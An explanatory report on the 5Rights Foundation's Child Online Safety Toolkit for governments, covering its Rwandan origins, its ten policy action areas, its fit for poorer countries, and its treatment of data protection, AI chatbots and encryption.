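# The 5Rights Foundation's Child Online Safety Toolkit for Policymakers

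## What is the toolkit, and where did it come from?

The Child Online Safety Toolkit is a free guide for governments on protecting children who use digital technology. The British charity 5Rights Foundation published it on 16 May 2022. It runs to more than 180 pages and includes a model policy, which a government can adopt whole or change to fit its own law and institutions. The rest covers ten fields of government work, with checklists, a glossary, summaries of the main international documents and examples from different countries.

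Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the UK's House of Lords, founded 5Rights and chaired it when the toolkit appeared. The charity campaigns for companies to build children's rights into digital products by default. In *5Rights awarded inaugural Privacy and Human Rights Award*, the charity says it helped shape UN guidance on children's rights online and the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a data protection code.

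5Rights wrote the toolkit for policymakers and the people who carry out their policies. Kidron (2022), in *A model policy for child online protection*, explained that some countries could use it as a starting point, while others could check an existing policy against it. Most governments had already signed agreements on children's safety and rights but lacked a practical way to act on them. Howard Taylor, who headed the Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children, said at the launch that countries all over the world "were really struggling to develop their national frameworks" and needed a how-to guide, according to the 5Rights Foundation. Taylor's organisation paid for the toolkit, so he was not a neutral judge of the need for it, but 5Rights had already seen the same problem in Rwanda.

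### The Rwandan policy

In early 2018 Kidron met Rwanda's minister for information and communications technology (ICT). They discussed the obstacles every country faces in protecting children online, including unclear definitions, weak institutions, missing data protection law, too little training and the commercial interests of technology companies. Davidson, Kidron and Phillips write in *Child Online Protection in Rwanda* that Kidron and Julia Davidson, a professor of criminology at the University of East London, then agreed to write a national policy for the government, working with the University of Rwanda. The money came from End Violence's fund. End Violence's online safety initiative, Safe Online, lists a grant of $186,094 for November 2018 to July 2019 in *Creating and Supporting a Child Online Protection Policy in Rwanda*.

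The researchers' literature search found no study of child online protection in Rwanda, and only 8% of people aged 14 to 19 there had internet access. So they gathered views from 12 local experts, including educators, lawyers, advocates and officials, and from 30 academics at a workshop. All the academics said they did not know enough about the subject. Respondents worried most about pornography, unwanted teenage pregnancy, online gender-based violence and security problems such as hacked accounts.

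The second of those worries, unwanted pregnancy, shows why the project put so much weight on vocabulary. Davidson and her co-authors point out that these pregnancies often resulted from the rape or sexual exploitation of a child, which the respondents' milder label obscured. The first measure in the policy they drafted was therefore a published manual of definitions. Enforcement was another gap. 5Rights Foundation's *Working with the Government of Rwanda to support children online* describes how several Rwandan ministers travelled to Scotland for workshops with the police there.

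The draft went to the minister on 20 February 2019. It had eight policy areas:

- institutional capacity
- law and regulation
- a response system for online abuse
- technical controls
- education
- public awareness
- research and development
- global cooperation

The policy came with a five-year implementation plan because the project's expert panel and Rwandan officials had found that a high-level policy alone gave too little guidance. For each measure, the plan listed a responsible authority and a step for every year from 2019 to 2023. For example, on corporate responsibility, the government was to hold an industry roundtable in the first year, publish standards for safety by design (protections built into a product from the start) in the second, provide safety software and filters in the third, make regional arrangements with providers in the fourth, and review the results in the fifth.

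Rwanda's cabinet adopted the policy on 25 June 2019, after the government had made a few changes, which Davidson and colleagues list. Among the minor changes, officials merged education with public awareness, leaving seven areas, and renamed the steering committee an advisory committee. More substantively, the government removed the requirement that industry standards be mandatory and that the ICT ministry oversee them, although businesses would still have to show what they had done for children's safety. It also added internet surveillance. Under the adopted text, the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Rwanda Child Online Protection Policy* (2019), authorities are to search the internet for content harmful to children, store what they find for investigations and build a database of abuse images. The policy also lists surveillance by public institutions among the risks that children face online.

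That addition matters more in Rwanda than it might elsewhere. The digital rights network APC describes strict censorship and increased surveillance there, and notes that Freedom House, which rates countries' internet freedom, classed Rwanda as "Not Free" in 2024.

The adopted policy had a five-year budget of 1.52 billion Rwandan francs. The largest share, 500 million, went to education and public awareness, and the smallest, 20 million, went to legal and regulatory work.

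The record of what happened next is patchy. By June 2020, 5,000 undergraduates at the University of Rwanda had taken a training module on child online protection, but the pandemic delayed the pilot of a national awareness campaign. Both facts come from the University of East London's *Think of the children; Safeguarding children online from harm*, which the university submitted to a national research assessment to show its own impact. In June 2023, campaigners and officials in Kigali launched a three-month campaign on online safety. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times linked this campaign to the 2019 policy in *Photos safer internet three month campaign on child online safety launched*.

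*Ministerial Instructions on Child Online Protection* (2024), issued in January 2024 by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, is firmer evidence of follow-through and cites the 2019 policy as part of its basis. Online content providers must now offer filters, label content as suitable for children or not, and give users a way to report harmful material. Internet service providers must block child abuse material as soon as someone identifies it, and cybercafés must block sites known to be harmful to children. The government thus restored some of the compulsion it had removed in 2019, though mainly as duties to filter, block and report. Rwanda is also considering limits on social media for under-16s, according to *Protecting Children Online in Africa Must Move from Policy to Practice*, by the African internet policy group CIPESA. All of this is evidence of activity, but student numbers and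 legal duties cannot show whether Rwandan children are safer.

In the introduction to the Chinese edition, 5Rights Foundation's *让儿童在线安全成为现实*, Kidron says that the groundwork for the toolkit was done for the Rwandan government and thanks it for supporting the reuse. The Rwandan draft also has similar wording. Its first policy area began with the aim of setting up a national steering committee and "a Stakeholder Group of experts to cover all areas" of the policy. The first action area in the English edition, 5Rights Foundation's *Child Online Safety Toolkit*, states the same aim in nearly the same words, after a new instruction to choose a lead ministry. 5Rights also kept the draft's division of online risks into content, contact, conduct and contract (commercial risks such as scams or data harvesting).

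### The treaty and the three documents

Rwanda's policy already drew on international standards. 5Rights based the whole toolkit on them, starting with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 UN treaty that sets out the rights of everyone under 18. It is the most widely ratified human rights treaty, and it binds every state that has ratified it.

The Convention predates the web, so governments need some account of what it requires online. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, supplied one in 2021 in General comment No. 25. 5Rights Foundation uses it to explain the Convention's four guiding principles:

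- Children have a right to freedom from discrimination (Article 2). The Committee warns that automated filtering, profiling and decision-making can discriminate when they rest on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data about a child.
- In all actions concerning children, their best interests must be a primary consideration (Article 3). Nobody originally designed the digital environment for children, the Committee observes, and states should apply this principle to its design, management and regulation.
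- Children have a right to life, survival and development (Article 6). Digital devices should not cause harm or replace face-to-face contact, and the first years of life may call for precautions.
- Children who can form their own views have a right to express them on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity (Article 12). The Committee wants governments to consult children on laws and policies, and companies to do so when they develop products.

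A general comment is the monitoring body's interpretation of duties that states have already accepted, which gives it authority even though it is not a treaty that states ratify. This general comment is the most detailed of the toolkit's sources on how a government should organise itself. For example, the Committee calls for one government body to coordinate policy on children's digital rights across departments, and for independent evaluation of that body's work.

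The second document is the 2020 edition of the Guidelines on Child Online Protection from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. They contain recommendations for children, parents and educators, industry, and policymakers. The ITU offers them as a non-binding blueprint for countries to adapt to their own laws and customs.

The Model National Response is also voluntary, but it is older and narrower. The WeProtect Global Alliance, an international body then led by the UK government, published it in 2015 to help countries build the capabilities to tackle child sexual exploitation and abuse. The Model National Response argues that a country cannot deal with online abuse in isolation and needs wider systems to prevent and respond to abuse of every kind.

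This third document seems to have been the original reason for the toolkit. Safe Online's grant description, *Creation of a Global Child Online Protection Policy Handbook*, gives the aim as "to bring the Model National Response to life". It does not mention the general comment, which the Committee issued about a year into the grant. By the launch, Kidron was presenting all three documents as foundations of a broader work on children's rights. 5Rights had a part in that shift, since it says it helped to shape the general comment.

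The toolkit has no legal force. 5Rights says that it does not seek to replace any existing agreement, and any pressure it puts on a government comes from the Convention. Kannan wrote in *The child online safety toolkit*, published in the Indian newspaper The Hindu in launch week, that using the toolkit is entirely up to countries or organisations within them.

### Drafting and launch

Kidron recalls that after Rwanda adopted its policy, other states and organisations asked 5Rights for a model they could build on. Safe Online granted $700,046 for the work, from March 2020 to May 2022. It expected the project to take 15 months, but the toolkit launched 26 months after the grant began. Safe Online granted a further $475,000 for May 2023 to May 2024, under the title *Global roll-out of the Child Online Safety Toolkit*. Including the Rwandan grant, Safe Online's funding totals about $1.36 million.

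5Rights drafted the text in Britain with help from colleagues in Europe, North America and Australia. It gives particular credit for the drafting to Davidson, who had co-written the Rwandan policy, and Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer at Doughty Street Chambers in London.

Accounts differ on which countries 5Rights consulted. The toolkit and Kidron both name Brazil, Cambodia, Colombia, Ghana, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. Safe Online names Albania, Ghana, Jordan, Peru and Vietnam, where it had other projects.

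The first list is much better supported. 5Rights names a local partner for the focus groups in each of its six countries, such as Red PaPaz in Colombia, the Alana Foundation in Brazil and UNICEF's offices in Zimbabwe and Cambodia. Safe Online first gave its list in the grant description, where it wrote that the project "will include" those consultations. A later Safe Online article, *5Rights Foundation's Award-Winning Toolkit Shows the Way for a Safe Digital World*, presents them as completed. But the same article also describes 5Rights as still working on the "Global Policy Handbook", the project's name before publication, and the page for the 2023 roll-out grant repeats the old description unchanged. The plan probably changed and Safe Online kept copying its early text, though neither organisation has said so.

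Kidron credits the toolkit's approach above all to hundreds of children and young people, and the toolkit quotes them throughout. A 13-year-old in Canada, for example, suspected that companies could find out whatever they wanted even with privacy settings on. It is unclear how many children worked on the toolkit itself, because 5Rights Foundation's *Partners* thanks "hundreds of young people" for their contributions to the toolkit and General comment No. 25 together.

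The toolkit is available in the six official languages of the UN (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), as well as Khmer and Brazilian Portuguese. 5Rights' list of consultations includes Cambodia and Brazil, where those last two are spoken.

Four of the charity's young advocates hosted the online launch. Prince Harry gave the opening remarks and called for new laws and for research into what large technology companies do "behind closed doors". Amani Abou-Zeid, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, and Jutta Urpilainen, the EU's commissioner for international partnerships, also spoke, as did Taylor.

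In September 2022 Kidron listed the toolkit's endorsers: the European Commission, the World Health Organization, the ITU, WeProtect and several children's charities and networks, including Plan International, Terre des Hommes, Eurochild and ECPAT International. Endorsing the toolkit did not commit them to using it, and two of the endorsers, the ITU and WeProtect, had published documents that the toolkit was written to promote.

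Both 5Rights and Safe Online have since called the toolkit "award-winning" without naming the award. They probably mean the 2022 Lovie Award for Best Non-Profit Website, which the toolkit's website won, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights Child Safety Toolkit Wins 2022 Lovie Award for Excellence*. The Lovies are prizes for work on the internet.

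## How does a government use it to write a policy?

A government can start with the model policy at the back of the toolkit or with the much longer guide before it. The model policy is a complete text of just over a dozen pages, and a ministry could adopt it as it stands. The guide helps officials decide what to change. After short chapters on how to use the guide and on children's rights, it explains five considerations that apply to every decision. The ten policy action areas come next and fill about 130 pages, followed by summaries of international documents and a glossary from General comment No. 25.

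5Rights Foundation's *Ten Policy Action Areas* covers these subjects, in order:

1. Institutional capacity
2. Legal and regulatory frameworks
3. Personal data and identity
4. Response and support systems
5. Business and children's rights
6. Training for professionals
7. Education for children and parents
8. Public awareness campaigns
9. Research
10. Cooperation with other countries

Most of these were already in the Rwandan draft. Personal data, business and training now have their own areas, and technical controls no longer do.

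### The five considerations

5Rights Foundation begins its first consideration, risk and harm, by saying that governments should write their strategies "primarily to maximise the benefits children can gain from digital technologies". The duty to reduce harm follows from that aim. Few children suffer the most serious harms, such as sexual abuse, but millions have experienced some kind of harm online, and one harm can lead to another. To check that they have considered the full range of risks, officials use the "4Cs", a grouping from the European research project CO:RE that sorts risks by the position the child is in.

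| Type of risk | The child is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content | a recipient | violent or extremist material, pornography, misinformation |
| Contact | a participant | stalking, sexual grooming, recruitment by extremists |
| Conduct | an actor | bullying, sexual pressure, communities that encourage self-harm |
| Contract | a consumer | fraud, gambling, sexual extortion, persuasive design |

Privacy, health and discrimination risks arise in all four categories. The grouping is useful because a government that thinks only of pornography and predators will overlook risks such as betting apps. Risk also differs between children. Girls are more likely to suffer abuse, but the abuse of boys is often more severe, according to the 5Rights Foundation, and ideas about masculinity make it harder to detect.

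Access and inclusion come next, because a policy that reaches only well-connected children widens the gap between them and other children. 5Rights Foundation recommends publishing material in several languages and using pictures where few people read well. Children and parents should help develop the material.

The third consideration is the chain of responsibility, which runs from government, police and companies to schools, families and children. The Child Online Safety Toolkit says that "some links in the chain bear a greater weight of responsibility". For example, the provider of a service that children are likely to use should look for risky features before any child uses it. Children and parents should not have to manage risks they barely understand or control, and their consent does not release an organisation from its duties.

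Child-centred design, the fourth, means building children's safety, privacy and other rights into a product from the start. It rests on the precautionary principle that plausible, serious harms should be addressed before they are proven. The 5Rights Foundation admits that safety and privacy can conflict, and gives encryption as an example, because campaigners against child sexual abuse and defenders of privacy often want opposite things. It advises policymakers to put the child's best interests first and reach a practical result, so that children do not remain at risk during years of circular debate. This advice helps less than it seems to, because privacy is one of the child's own rights, so both sides can claim to be acting in the child's interests.

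The last consideration, effectiveness, covers money, enforcement and evidence. The toolkit advises governments to budget across departments, monitor results and ask children how the policy affects them. Where evidence is missing or disputed, it suggests taking precautions or borrowing methods that work elsewhere, such as health and safety rules.

### How an action area works

Every action area opens with a passage from General comment No. 25, so that officials can see which duty under the Convention they would be meeting. It then gives a short objective and numbered model text, which reappears almost unchanged in the model policy at the back.

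The roadmap turns each numbered step into a yes-or-no question about whether the government has taken it. An official who answers yes writes down the details, and one who answers no gets a list of things to do. After the roadmap, the toolkit provides more extracts from international documents, checklists to fill in, and examples from other countries.

The toolkit gives much more help with some problems than with others. It lists eight actions for a government whose leader has made no public commitment to child online safety. If a country's schools teach nothing about how companies use data, the toolkit offers a single line referring the government back to earlier steps. It repeats that line for critical thinking and for schools' safety procedures.

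### Area 1 in an invented country

In Area 1, institutional capacity, the government decides who will do the work in the other areas. Suppose that Varenia, an invented country, has no policy on child online safety. Its communications ministry, which is extending mobile broadband to rural districts, could lead the work, and so could its children's ministry, which runs a working group on violence against children.

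The model text begins with a public commitment by the prime minister or president (step 1a). Varenia has no such commitment, so its officials turn to the roadmap. They gather evidence, using international data where the country has none, look for supporters inside and outside government, and review existing work on violence and cybersecurity. Then they draw up a plan with a cost, a date and a responsible body for each action, and take it to the country's leaders for approval. The plan must also involve a lead agency, which the model text introduces only in the next step, so Varenia would have to carry out the two steps together.

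In step 1b, the government designates a lead ministry or agency. The 5Rights Foundation says a government may choose it for its "authority, expertise, resources, capacity or enthusiasm", and warns that the choice may affect which parts of child online safety get priority. The toolkit lists the health ministry as the lead in Tanzania, the communications ministry in Ghana and a regulator in Ethiopia.

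To help with the decision, the toolkit includes a SWOT analysis, a standard comparison of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Officials complete one for each candidate. Varenia's might look like this:

| | Communications ministry | Children's ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Already regulates the network operators | Works with social workers every day |
| Weaknesses | Has no child protection staff | Has little influence over technology companies |
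| Opportunities | Can add safety conditions to the rural broadband programme | Can extend its working group on violence |
| Threats | Depends on a funding deal with the largest operator | Expects a budget cut next year |

The table is based on pointed questions, including whether the ministry has agreements with telecoms or technology companies that could conflict with the role, whether it performs badly in its existing work, and whether its minister is about to leave. The tool has no scores or weights, so it helps organise the argument, but the government still has to weigh the answers itself. Varenia might pick the communications ministry because the broadband programme has money, and rely on other ministries to watch its dealings with the operator.

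The lead ministry then publishes a manual of definitions (1c). It can use the toolkit's glossary and the Luxembourg Guidelines, an international guide to terms for child sexual exploitation and abuse. Next it sets up a national steering committee (1d), whose members cover education, health, justice, consumer and data protection, policing, technology and family services. The committee writes the action plan, oversees its delivery and reports regularly to the lead ministry. In Varenia, the children's ministry contributes to the policy through this committee.

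In step 1e, the government brings in people with a stake in the policy, either as a formal group or through looser consultation. Officials can use a table to find them, which has columns for representative, category, organisation and role. The categories include children, parents and educators, industry, police, health services, network operators, and specialists in subjects such as auditing algorithms. The role of the police, for instance, is to make sure the policy is enforceable. One of the two sample entries for children is 5Rights' youth advisory group, which Varenia would replace with a local one.

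This step contradicts the toolkit's chapter on children's rights. Under the model text, stakeholders should concentrate on carrying out the policy rather than making it. But in the chapter, 5Rights Foundation calls for consulting children at every stage, including when a government first develops the policy. It recommends a model by Laura Lundy, a scholar of children's rights, which has four tests: children need a safe space to form views, help in expressing them, an audience with the power to decide, and evidence that someone took their views seriously. Involving children only after the decisions have been made fails the last test. 5Rights gives no reason for the restriction. It may be meant to stop companies from writing their own rules, but as written it also covers children.

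Varenia's government must then define everyone's responsibilities (1f), including minimum standards for the companies that run networks, make devices and provide services. Next, it sets performance indicators (1g). Each part of the plan needs an accountable person or body, staff, money and a measure of progress, and the committee reviews the measures as technology changes. Officials can find examples of indicators in the Rwandan plan, which the roadmap cites. Varenia might count the police districts with a trained investigator and separately ask children whether they know where to report abuse, since the number of districts could rise without more children knowing where to report.

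The last step is an audit of existing policies (1h). Officials go through a checklist of 21 fields, from the national broadband plan and the school curriculum to gambling, advertising and financial crime. They tick each one that deals with child online safety. Where one does not, they record the gap, propose a change and report it to the stakeholder group. In Varenia they might find a gambling law that covers betting shops but not apps. The audit costs little and may produce quick results, because amending a law is often easier than passing a new one.

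### What the other areas require

Most of what 5Rights wants from technology companies is in area 3 (personal data), area 5 (business) and the part of area 4 on removing content. The remaining areas mostly concern public services.

Area 2 covers the law. Governments should bring criminal law into line with international standards, train investigators and ratify the relevant treaties. 5Rights Foundation also warns that stronger laws can criminalise the children they are meant to protect. If two teenagers willingly exchange sexual images of themselves, unclear law may leave them unsure whether they have committed an offence. Even if nobody prosecutes them, that doubt can damage their trust and sense of control.

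Under step 2d of the roadmap, the justice system must do all it can to avoid criminalising children over matters such as cyberbullying or image-based sexual abuse, and must give children who break the law support and a lawyer. Under step 4e, authorities should, where possible, move such cases out of the criminal courts and into counselling or restorative justice, in which the offender makes amends to the victim. They should also find out why the child did it, because a child who spreads an image may be acting under threat. The roadmap makes an exception for serious cases and lets each country decide which cases are serious.

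The rest of area 4 concerns victims and offenders. Governments should manage the risk that known offenders pose, fund psychological support for victims and their families, and strengthen "one-stop centres" that offer medical and legal help in one place. In Albania, one of the examples, a child who reports online violence to the national helpline gets counselling immediately.

In area 6, the 5Rights Foundation calls for training everyone in the law enforcement chain, "from first responders to judges", as well as people who work with children in schools and health services. It also wants sessions on child online safety to become compulsory in teaching, social work, health work and psychology degrees. Officials can find gaps in training by filling in a grid with professions down one side and subjects such as victim support along the top. In each box, they enter an existing course or mark a gap.

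Under Area 7, every school has a child protection lead (7a), who makes sure that the school adopts and enforces an online safety policy. The lead also receives concerns and passes reports of harm to the authorities. Lessons should cover sexuality and consent, the use of personal data, and how to judge information, and parents should have classes too. The roadmap warns that while many of the free digital literacy courses from technology companies are good, they tend to leave out the commercial risks of the companies' own products.

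For area 8, public awareness, 5Rights Foundation advises governments to write separate messages for different groups, including children with learning disabilities and children without parental guidance. The messages should not frighten people or imply that girls should stay offline. The toolkit reproduces a campaign plan for Rwanda from the advertising agency Karmarama, with the slogan "Use the Internet. Don't let it use you." But 5Rights Foundation cautions that a campaign cannot replace schooling, staff training, safer products or companies' duties.

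Area 9 calls for a central research fund, ethical rules for studies involving children, and centres of expertise within existing universities or health bodies. Under step 9f, governments should create frameworks for social media and other companies to share data for research in children's best interests. This is one of the more ambitious steps, since without a company's records, outsiders can learn little about what its platform shows children. The roadmap is much weaker than this aim, because its advice to a government without such a framework is to ask the companies for data, alone or with other countries, which would not oblige them to share any.

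Area 10, global cooperation, includes formal agreements with other countries and joint work between police forces. Governments should also share their model laws and experience (10d). Richer governments could partner with a poorer country, pay for legal help or translation, or run workshops for its front-line staff.

### Can one template suit every country?

Together, the ten areas contain 56 numbered steps. The model text for each area introduces its steps with the words "each of the steps below is necessary". 5Rights doesn't rank the steps or estimate their cost, and unlike the Rwandan plan, the toolkit has no timetable.

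A poorer state could not staff everything the toolkit recommends. Besides a lead in every school, it would need an independent data protection authority, a research centre, a public hotline and trained people throughout the courts and health service. Its police would need a dedicated unit for child sexual exploitation. The toolkit quotes the Model National Response, which recommends that officers in such a unit stay in post for at least two years and have their own premises, equipment and mental health support. A country short of detectives would have to take those officers off other work.

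The sample checklist for reviewing national law (area 2) also assumes that a country already has many laws and regulatory bodies. 5Rights filled it in with British examples, such as the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the Gambling Act 2005 and advertising codes that an industry body runs with support from the communications regulator. Users can replace these with their own laws, and a blank version follows. But for a country without a gambling commission or an advertising watchdog, the example shows a completed form without explaining how to fill in a blank one. At least in the Chinese edition, the example also wrongly classes General comment No. 25 as a treaty, which a careless user might copy.

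Britain does not meet the standard either. The checklist records nothing on child online safety in British laws on health, equality and financial crime. 5Rights Foundation cites the UK Council for Internet Safety, a forum for government, industry and charities, as an example of a stakeholder group, but notes that it has no formal link to a steering group's action plan, which area 1 recommends. Such gaps in a rich country with long experience suggest that complete adoption is a distant goal for most others.

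The toolkit is "designed to be adaptable to any context", according to 5Rights Foundation's *Making Child Online Safety a Reality*, and contains a model policy that governments can "adopt and adapt". The details partly support this claim. A government can extend an existing committee instead of creating one, and the same authority can run several areas. Neighbouring countries can share a research centre. A school's child protection lead can come from outside the school, for example from a village child protection committee. Many of the examples come from outside wealthy countries. Cambodia placed its plan against online sexual exploitation within a broader plan on violence against children, and Ghana put offences such as grooming and sexual extortion into a general cybersecurity law.

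These options reduce the number of new institutions a country needs, but the existing ones still need people and money. Adaptation can also weaken a policy, as it did when Rwanda dropped compulsory industry standards. A government could make similar changes to the toolkit's text and still describe its policy as based on the toolkit.

5Rights Foundation warns that a policy without enough money, or a partnership without capacity, is "something which exists only on paper" and will not protect children. Adopting all 56 steps and funding only a few would therefore be a poor choice. Step 1g partly guards against this by requiring people and money for every part of the plan. A government that applied it strictly would leave out whatever it could not pay for, but would still have to decide for itself whether a police unit, a helpline or teacher training should come first.

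## How does it serve 5Rights' campaign to regulate technology and AI?

The toolkit supports 5Rights' effort to get governments to adopt national policies on children's rights online. The other half of 5Rights' strategy is to get them to pass laws that bind technology companies. 5Rights Foundation (2023) made both requests to the UN while diplomats were preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that member states adopted in September 2024. It offered the toolkit as the guide to writing a policy. As examples of good law, it named the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a similar code in California and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

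Both requests come from a joint paper by 14 organisations, including 5Rights, Save the Children and Plan International. 5Rights therefore cannot claim sole credit for anything similar in the Compact.

5Rights also argued for common rules. Companies sell the same product everywhere, but how well it protects a child depends on where the child lives, because only a handful of countries have the necessary laws. To avoid a patchwork of national rules, 5Rights asked the UN to commit to four existing tools: the British code, the toolkit, a technical standard from the engineers' association IEEE, and a design guide from the Digital Futures Commission. These may be good tools, but 5Rights was not a neutral judge of which ones the world should use, because it had helped to shape the code, written the toolkit, created the standard with IEEE and hosted the commission.

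### The British code inside the toolkit

Step 3a of the toolkit gives officials who are writing a national strategy a particular law to imitate. The step covers data protection law for children, and the roadmap directs any government without such a law to the Age Appropriate Design Code, which 5Rights Foundation calls the gold standard. For wider data protection law, including definitions and enforcement, it suggests copying from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

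The code's 15 standards apply to online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company built them for adults. A company must assess the risks its use of data poses to children. Its default settings must be high privacy, with location tracking and profiling off unless it can show a compelling reason to turn them on. It may collect only the data it needs for the part of the service the child is using, and it may not nudge children into giving away more. If parents can monitor a child, the service must show the child when they are doing so. A company that doesn't know its users' ages can either establish them with a certainty that matches the risk or apply the code's protections to everyone.

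The toolkit lists changes that companies announced after the code took effect in September 2021. For example, Instagram stopped adults from messaging under-18s who did not follow them, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to under-16s after 9 pm. The companies' announcements cannot establish how far the code caused these changes or whether the changes worked. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, still had default privacy and location settings among its priorities for 2024–25, so the code had not resolved even these basic issues.

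The Compact submission's version of the 15 standards is stricter than the British original. 5Rights replaced the data protection assessment with a wider assessment of children's rights, required features that prolong use to be off by default, and banned profiling for targeted advertising. Courts elsewhere may reject even the British version. A federal judge blocked California's code on free speech grounds in September 2023, before it took effect.

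### Area 3: data and automated systems

Besides data protection law, area 3 deals with software that makes decisions about children or influences what they do. Step 3b calls for limits on automated decisions in criminal justice, welfare, health, education and private business. According to *Personal data, identity and autonomy*, the aim is for children to benefit from automated systems without suffering penalties or discrimination because of them. The step leaves each government to set the limits, such as which decisions software should never make and whether a family can demand that a person review an automated decision.

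Step 3c of the roadmap covers biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. 5Rights asks officials to check whether existing law covers such data and to write new rules if it does not. Those rules should apply to uses the child agrees to, such as unlocking a phone, and to uses the child has not agreed to or may not notice, such as a school's use of facial recognition at the gate or fingerprints to sell lunch. 5Rights cites a case in Chile where schools asked children for biometric data before giving them food.

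Under step 3d, governments should stop companies from using children's personal data to track and target them for commercial purposes. They should also regulate recommender systems, the software that chooses the next video, post or suggested friend, where these could drive children's behaviour or shape their opinions. General comment No. 25 is more definite, and in a passage that 5Rights reprints, the UN committee tells states to ban the commercial profiling of children of any age and advertising that relies on analysing their emotions or on virtual reality.

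The ICO gathered evidence on recommender systems in Britain, and 11 of the 20 respondents addressed the subject. Some said that designers try to maximise children's time on a platform because more time brings in more advertising money. This is opinion, though several respondents cited public statements by the platforms' executives. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on protecting minors now give governments acting on 3d a more detailed model than 5Rights could offer in 2022. They cover recommender systems, age checks and more private accounts.

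Under steps 3e and 3f, which concern enforcement, a government should set up bodies to collect information on child online safety, and name a regulator with the money and expertise to understand the systems companies use and their effects on children's rights. The regulator should be able to call on independent researchers. The examples are the ICO and Brazil's data protection authority. The roadmap says the regulator needs legal powers but does not list them, so a government would have to decide whether officials could demand internal documents, test an algorithm or question its engineers.

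### Area 5: what companies must do

Area 5 turns the idea of child-centred design into duties for companies. It has six steps:

- **5a:** Standards and codes of practice require designers, manufacturers and service providers to uphold children's rights. Companies assess the effects of their products on children, protect privacy at the level of the system or device, and deal with the risks of connected toys.
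- **5b:** Companies meet minimum standards and show how they have considered the 4Cs of online risk. The lead ministry writes the standards, which are mandatory.
- **5c:** Consistent age ratings apply to commercial content, games and online activities. Services unsuitable for children need age checks or adults-only areas.
- **5d:** Services have systems to identify harassment and unsuitable content, and children can report problems easily. A free public hotline gives expert advice.
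- **5e:** Companies switch off targeted advertising and data sharing with third parties. Governments can certify good products and penalise the makers of bad ones.
- **5f:** Companies remove risky features at the design stage, such as those that introduce children to adult strangers or recommend harmful content.

Step 5b matters most because it includes the compulsion that Rwanda removed from its policy in 2019. Under the roadmap, the standards should also cover age checks, moderation, terms of use, automated decisions and advertising. But the model it cites is a set of voluntary principles on child sexual abuse that five governments, including Britain and the United States, launched for technology companies. These principles don't give officials the wording for a binding rule.

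The model text is weaker than its source in one respect. Area 5 opens with a passage from the general comment in which the committee says states should make companies publish their assessments of the effects on children. The six steps require assessments but do not mention publication. Without publication, parents and researchers could not check a company's reasoning, and a weak regulator might never ask to see it.

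### What the toolkit knew about AI

5Rights published the toolkit about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Step 3b refers governments to the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, for rules on AI. Most of the detail comes from guidance by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which 5Rights reprinted at length. The guidance covers voice assistants that store children's recordings, facial recognition that is less accurate on children's faces, and chatbots that give poor advice.

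UNICEF's main example was a 2018 BBC test in which the reporter Geoff White posed as a child in trouble to two mental health apps, Wysa and Woebot. Neither told the apparent victim of sexual abuse to seek emergency help, according to the case study in *Safety*, and England's Children's Commissioner said the apps were not fit for children to use. UNICEF explained that such chatbots often picked a prepared reply by matching keywords. Today's chatbots generate their answers and can hold a conversation on almost any subject, so the 2018 result is a poor guide to how they would respond, but it is still a good reason to test them on the same kind of message.

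Far more children now use chatbots. *Me, Myself and AI*, a study by the British charity Internet Matters, found that nearly half of the children who use them do so for schoolwork and almost a quarter have asked them for advice. Some also look for comfort or company. Child Helpline International (2026), a network of children's helplines, reports that children increasingly use chatbots for emotional and mental health questions, and that this directly affects the helplines' work. It warns that a few children may lose track of the difference between the chatbot and reality. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* says few jurisdictions have rules written for chatbots.

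The toolkit's broader steps still apply to these products. A chatbot that acts as a friend may never make a formal decision about a child, so 3b hardly applies, but it can shape a child's behaviour and opinions, so 3d does. Its maker would also have to assess the risks under 5a. But the toolkit lacks specific standards, such as what a chatbot must do when a child mentions self-harm, or whether it may pretend to miss a child who logs off.

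5Rights has since tried to fill this gap. In evidence to the UK Parliament, it lists a 2022 report, *Shedding Light on AI*, that sets out a four-step process for overseeing AI systems. In its 2023 Compact submission, it asked governments to ban AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities and to make providers demonstrate that their systems do not manipulate children or treat them unfairly. It also asked that regulators' supervised trials of AI take account of children's needs, and that companies record the age ranges of users after release.

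5Rights addresses AI most fully in its *Children & AI Design Code* (2025). Contributors include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, and Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the ICO. The code covers any AI system that affects children, whether or not its makers had children in mind. According to 5Rights, it sets criteria the system must meet, describes possible risks, and provides a checklist for each stage of the system's life. Under the code, developers and deployers must both look for foreseeable risks and reduce them.

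The AI code is voluntary. When 5Rights launched it in Berlin, the charity asked companies to adopt it and regulators to write its provisions into enforceable standards (5Rights Foundation, *Reclaiming AI for the next generation*, 2025). A government using the toolkit could do this through step 5b, by including the AI code in its minimum standards. But the toolkit's 2022 text predates the 2025 code, so officials would have to learn about the code elsewhere.

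### The dispute over encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. This protects children's private conversations but also hides grooming and images of abuse. The toolkit cites reports of 65 million items of child abuse material to the main US reporting centre in 2020.

5Rights' advice to treat the child's best interests as decisive goes further than the Convention, which makes them only "a primary consideration" and so allows for others, including the privacy of adults. The advice also doesn't settle conflicts between children. Scanning messages helps a child whose abuser is sharing pictures, but it may harm a teenager asking a friend for help with a violent parent if someone else can read the conversation. Critics of scanning add that a government could use the same tool to search for political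 material.

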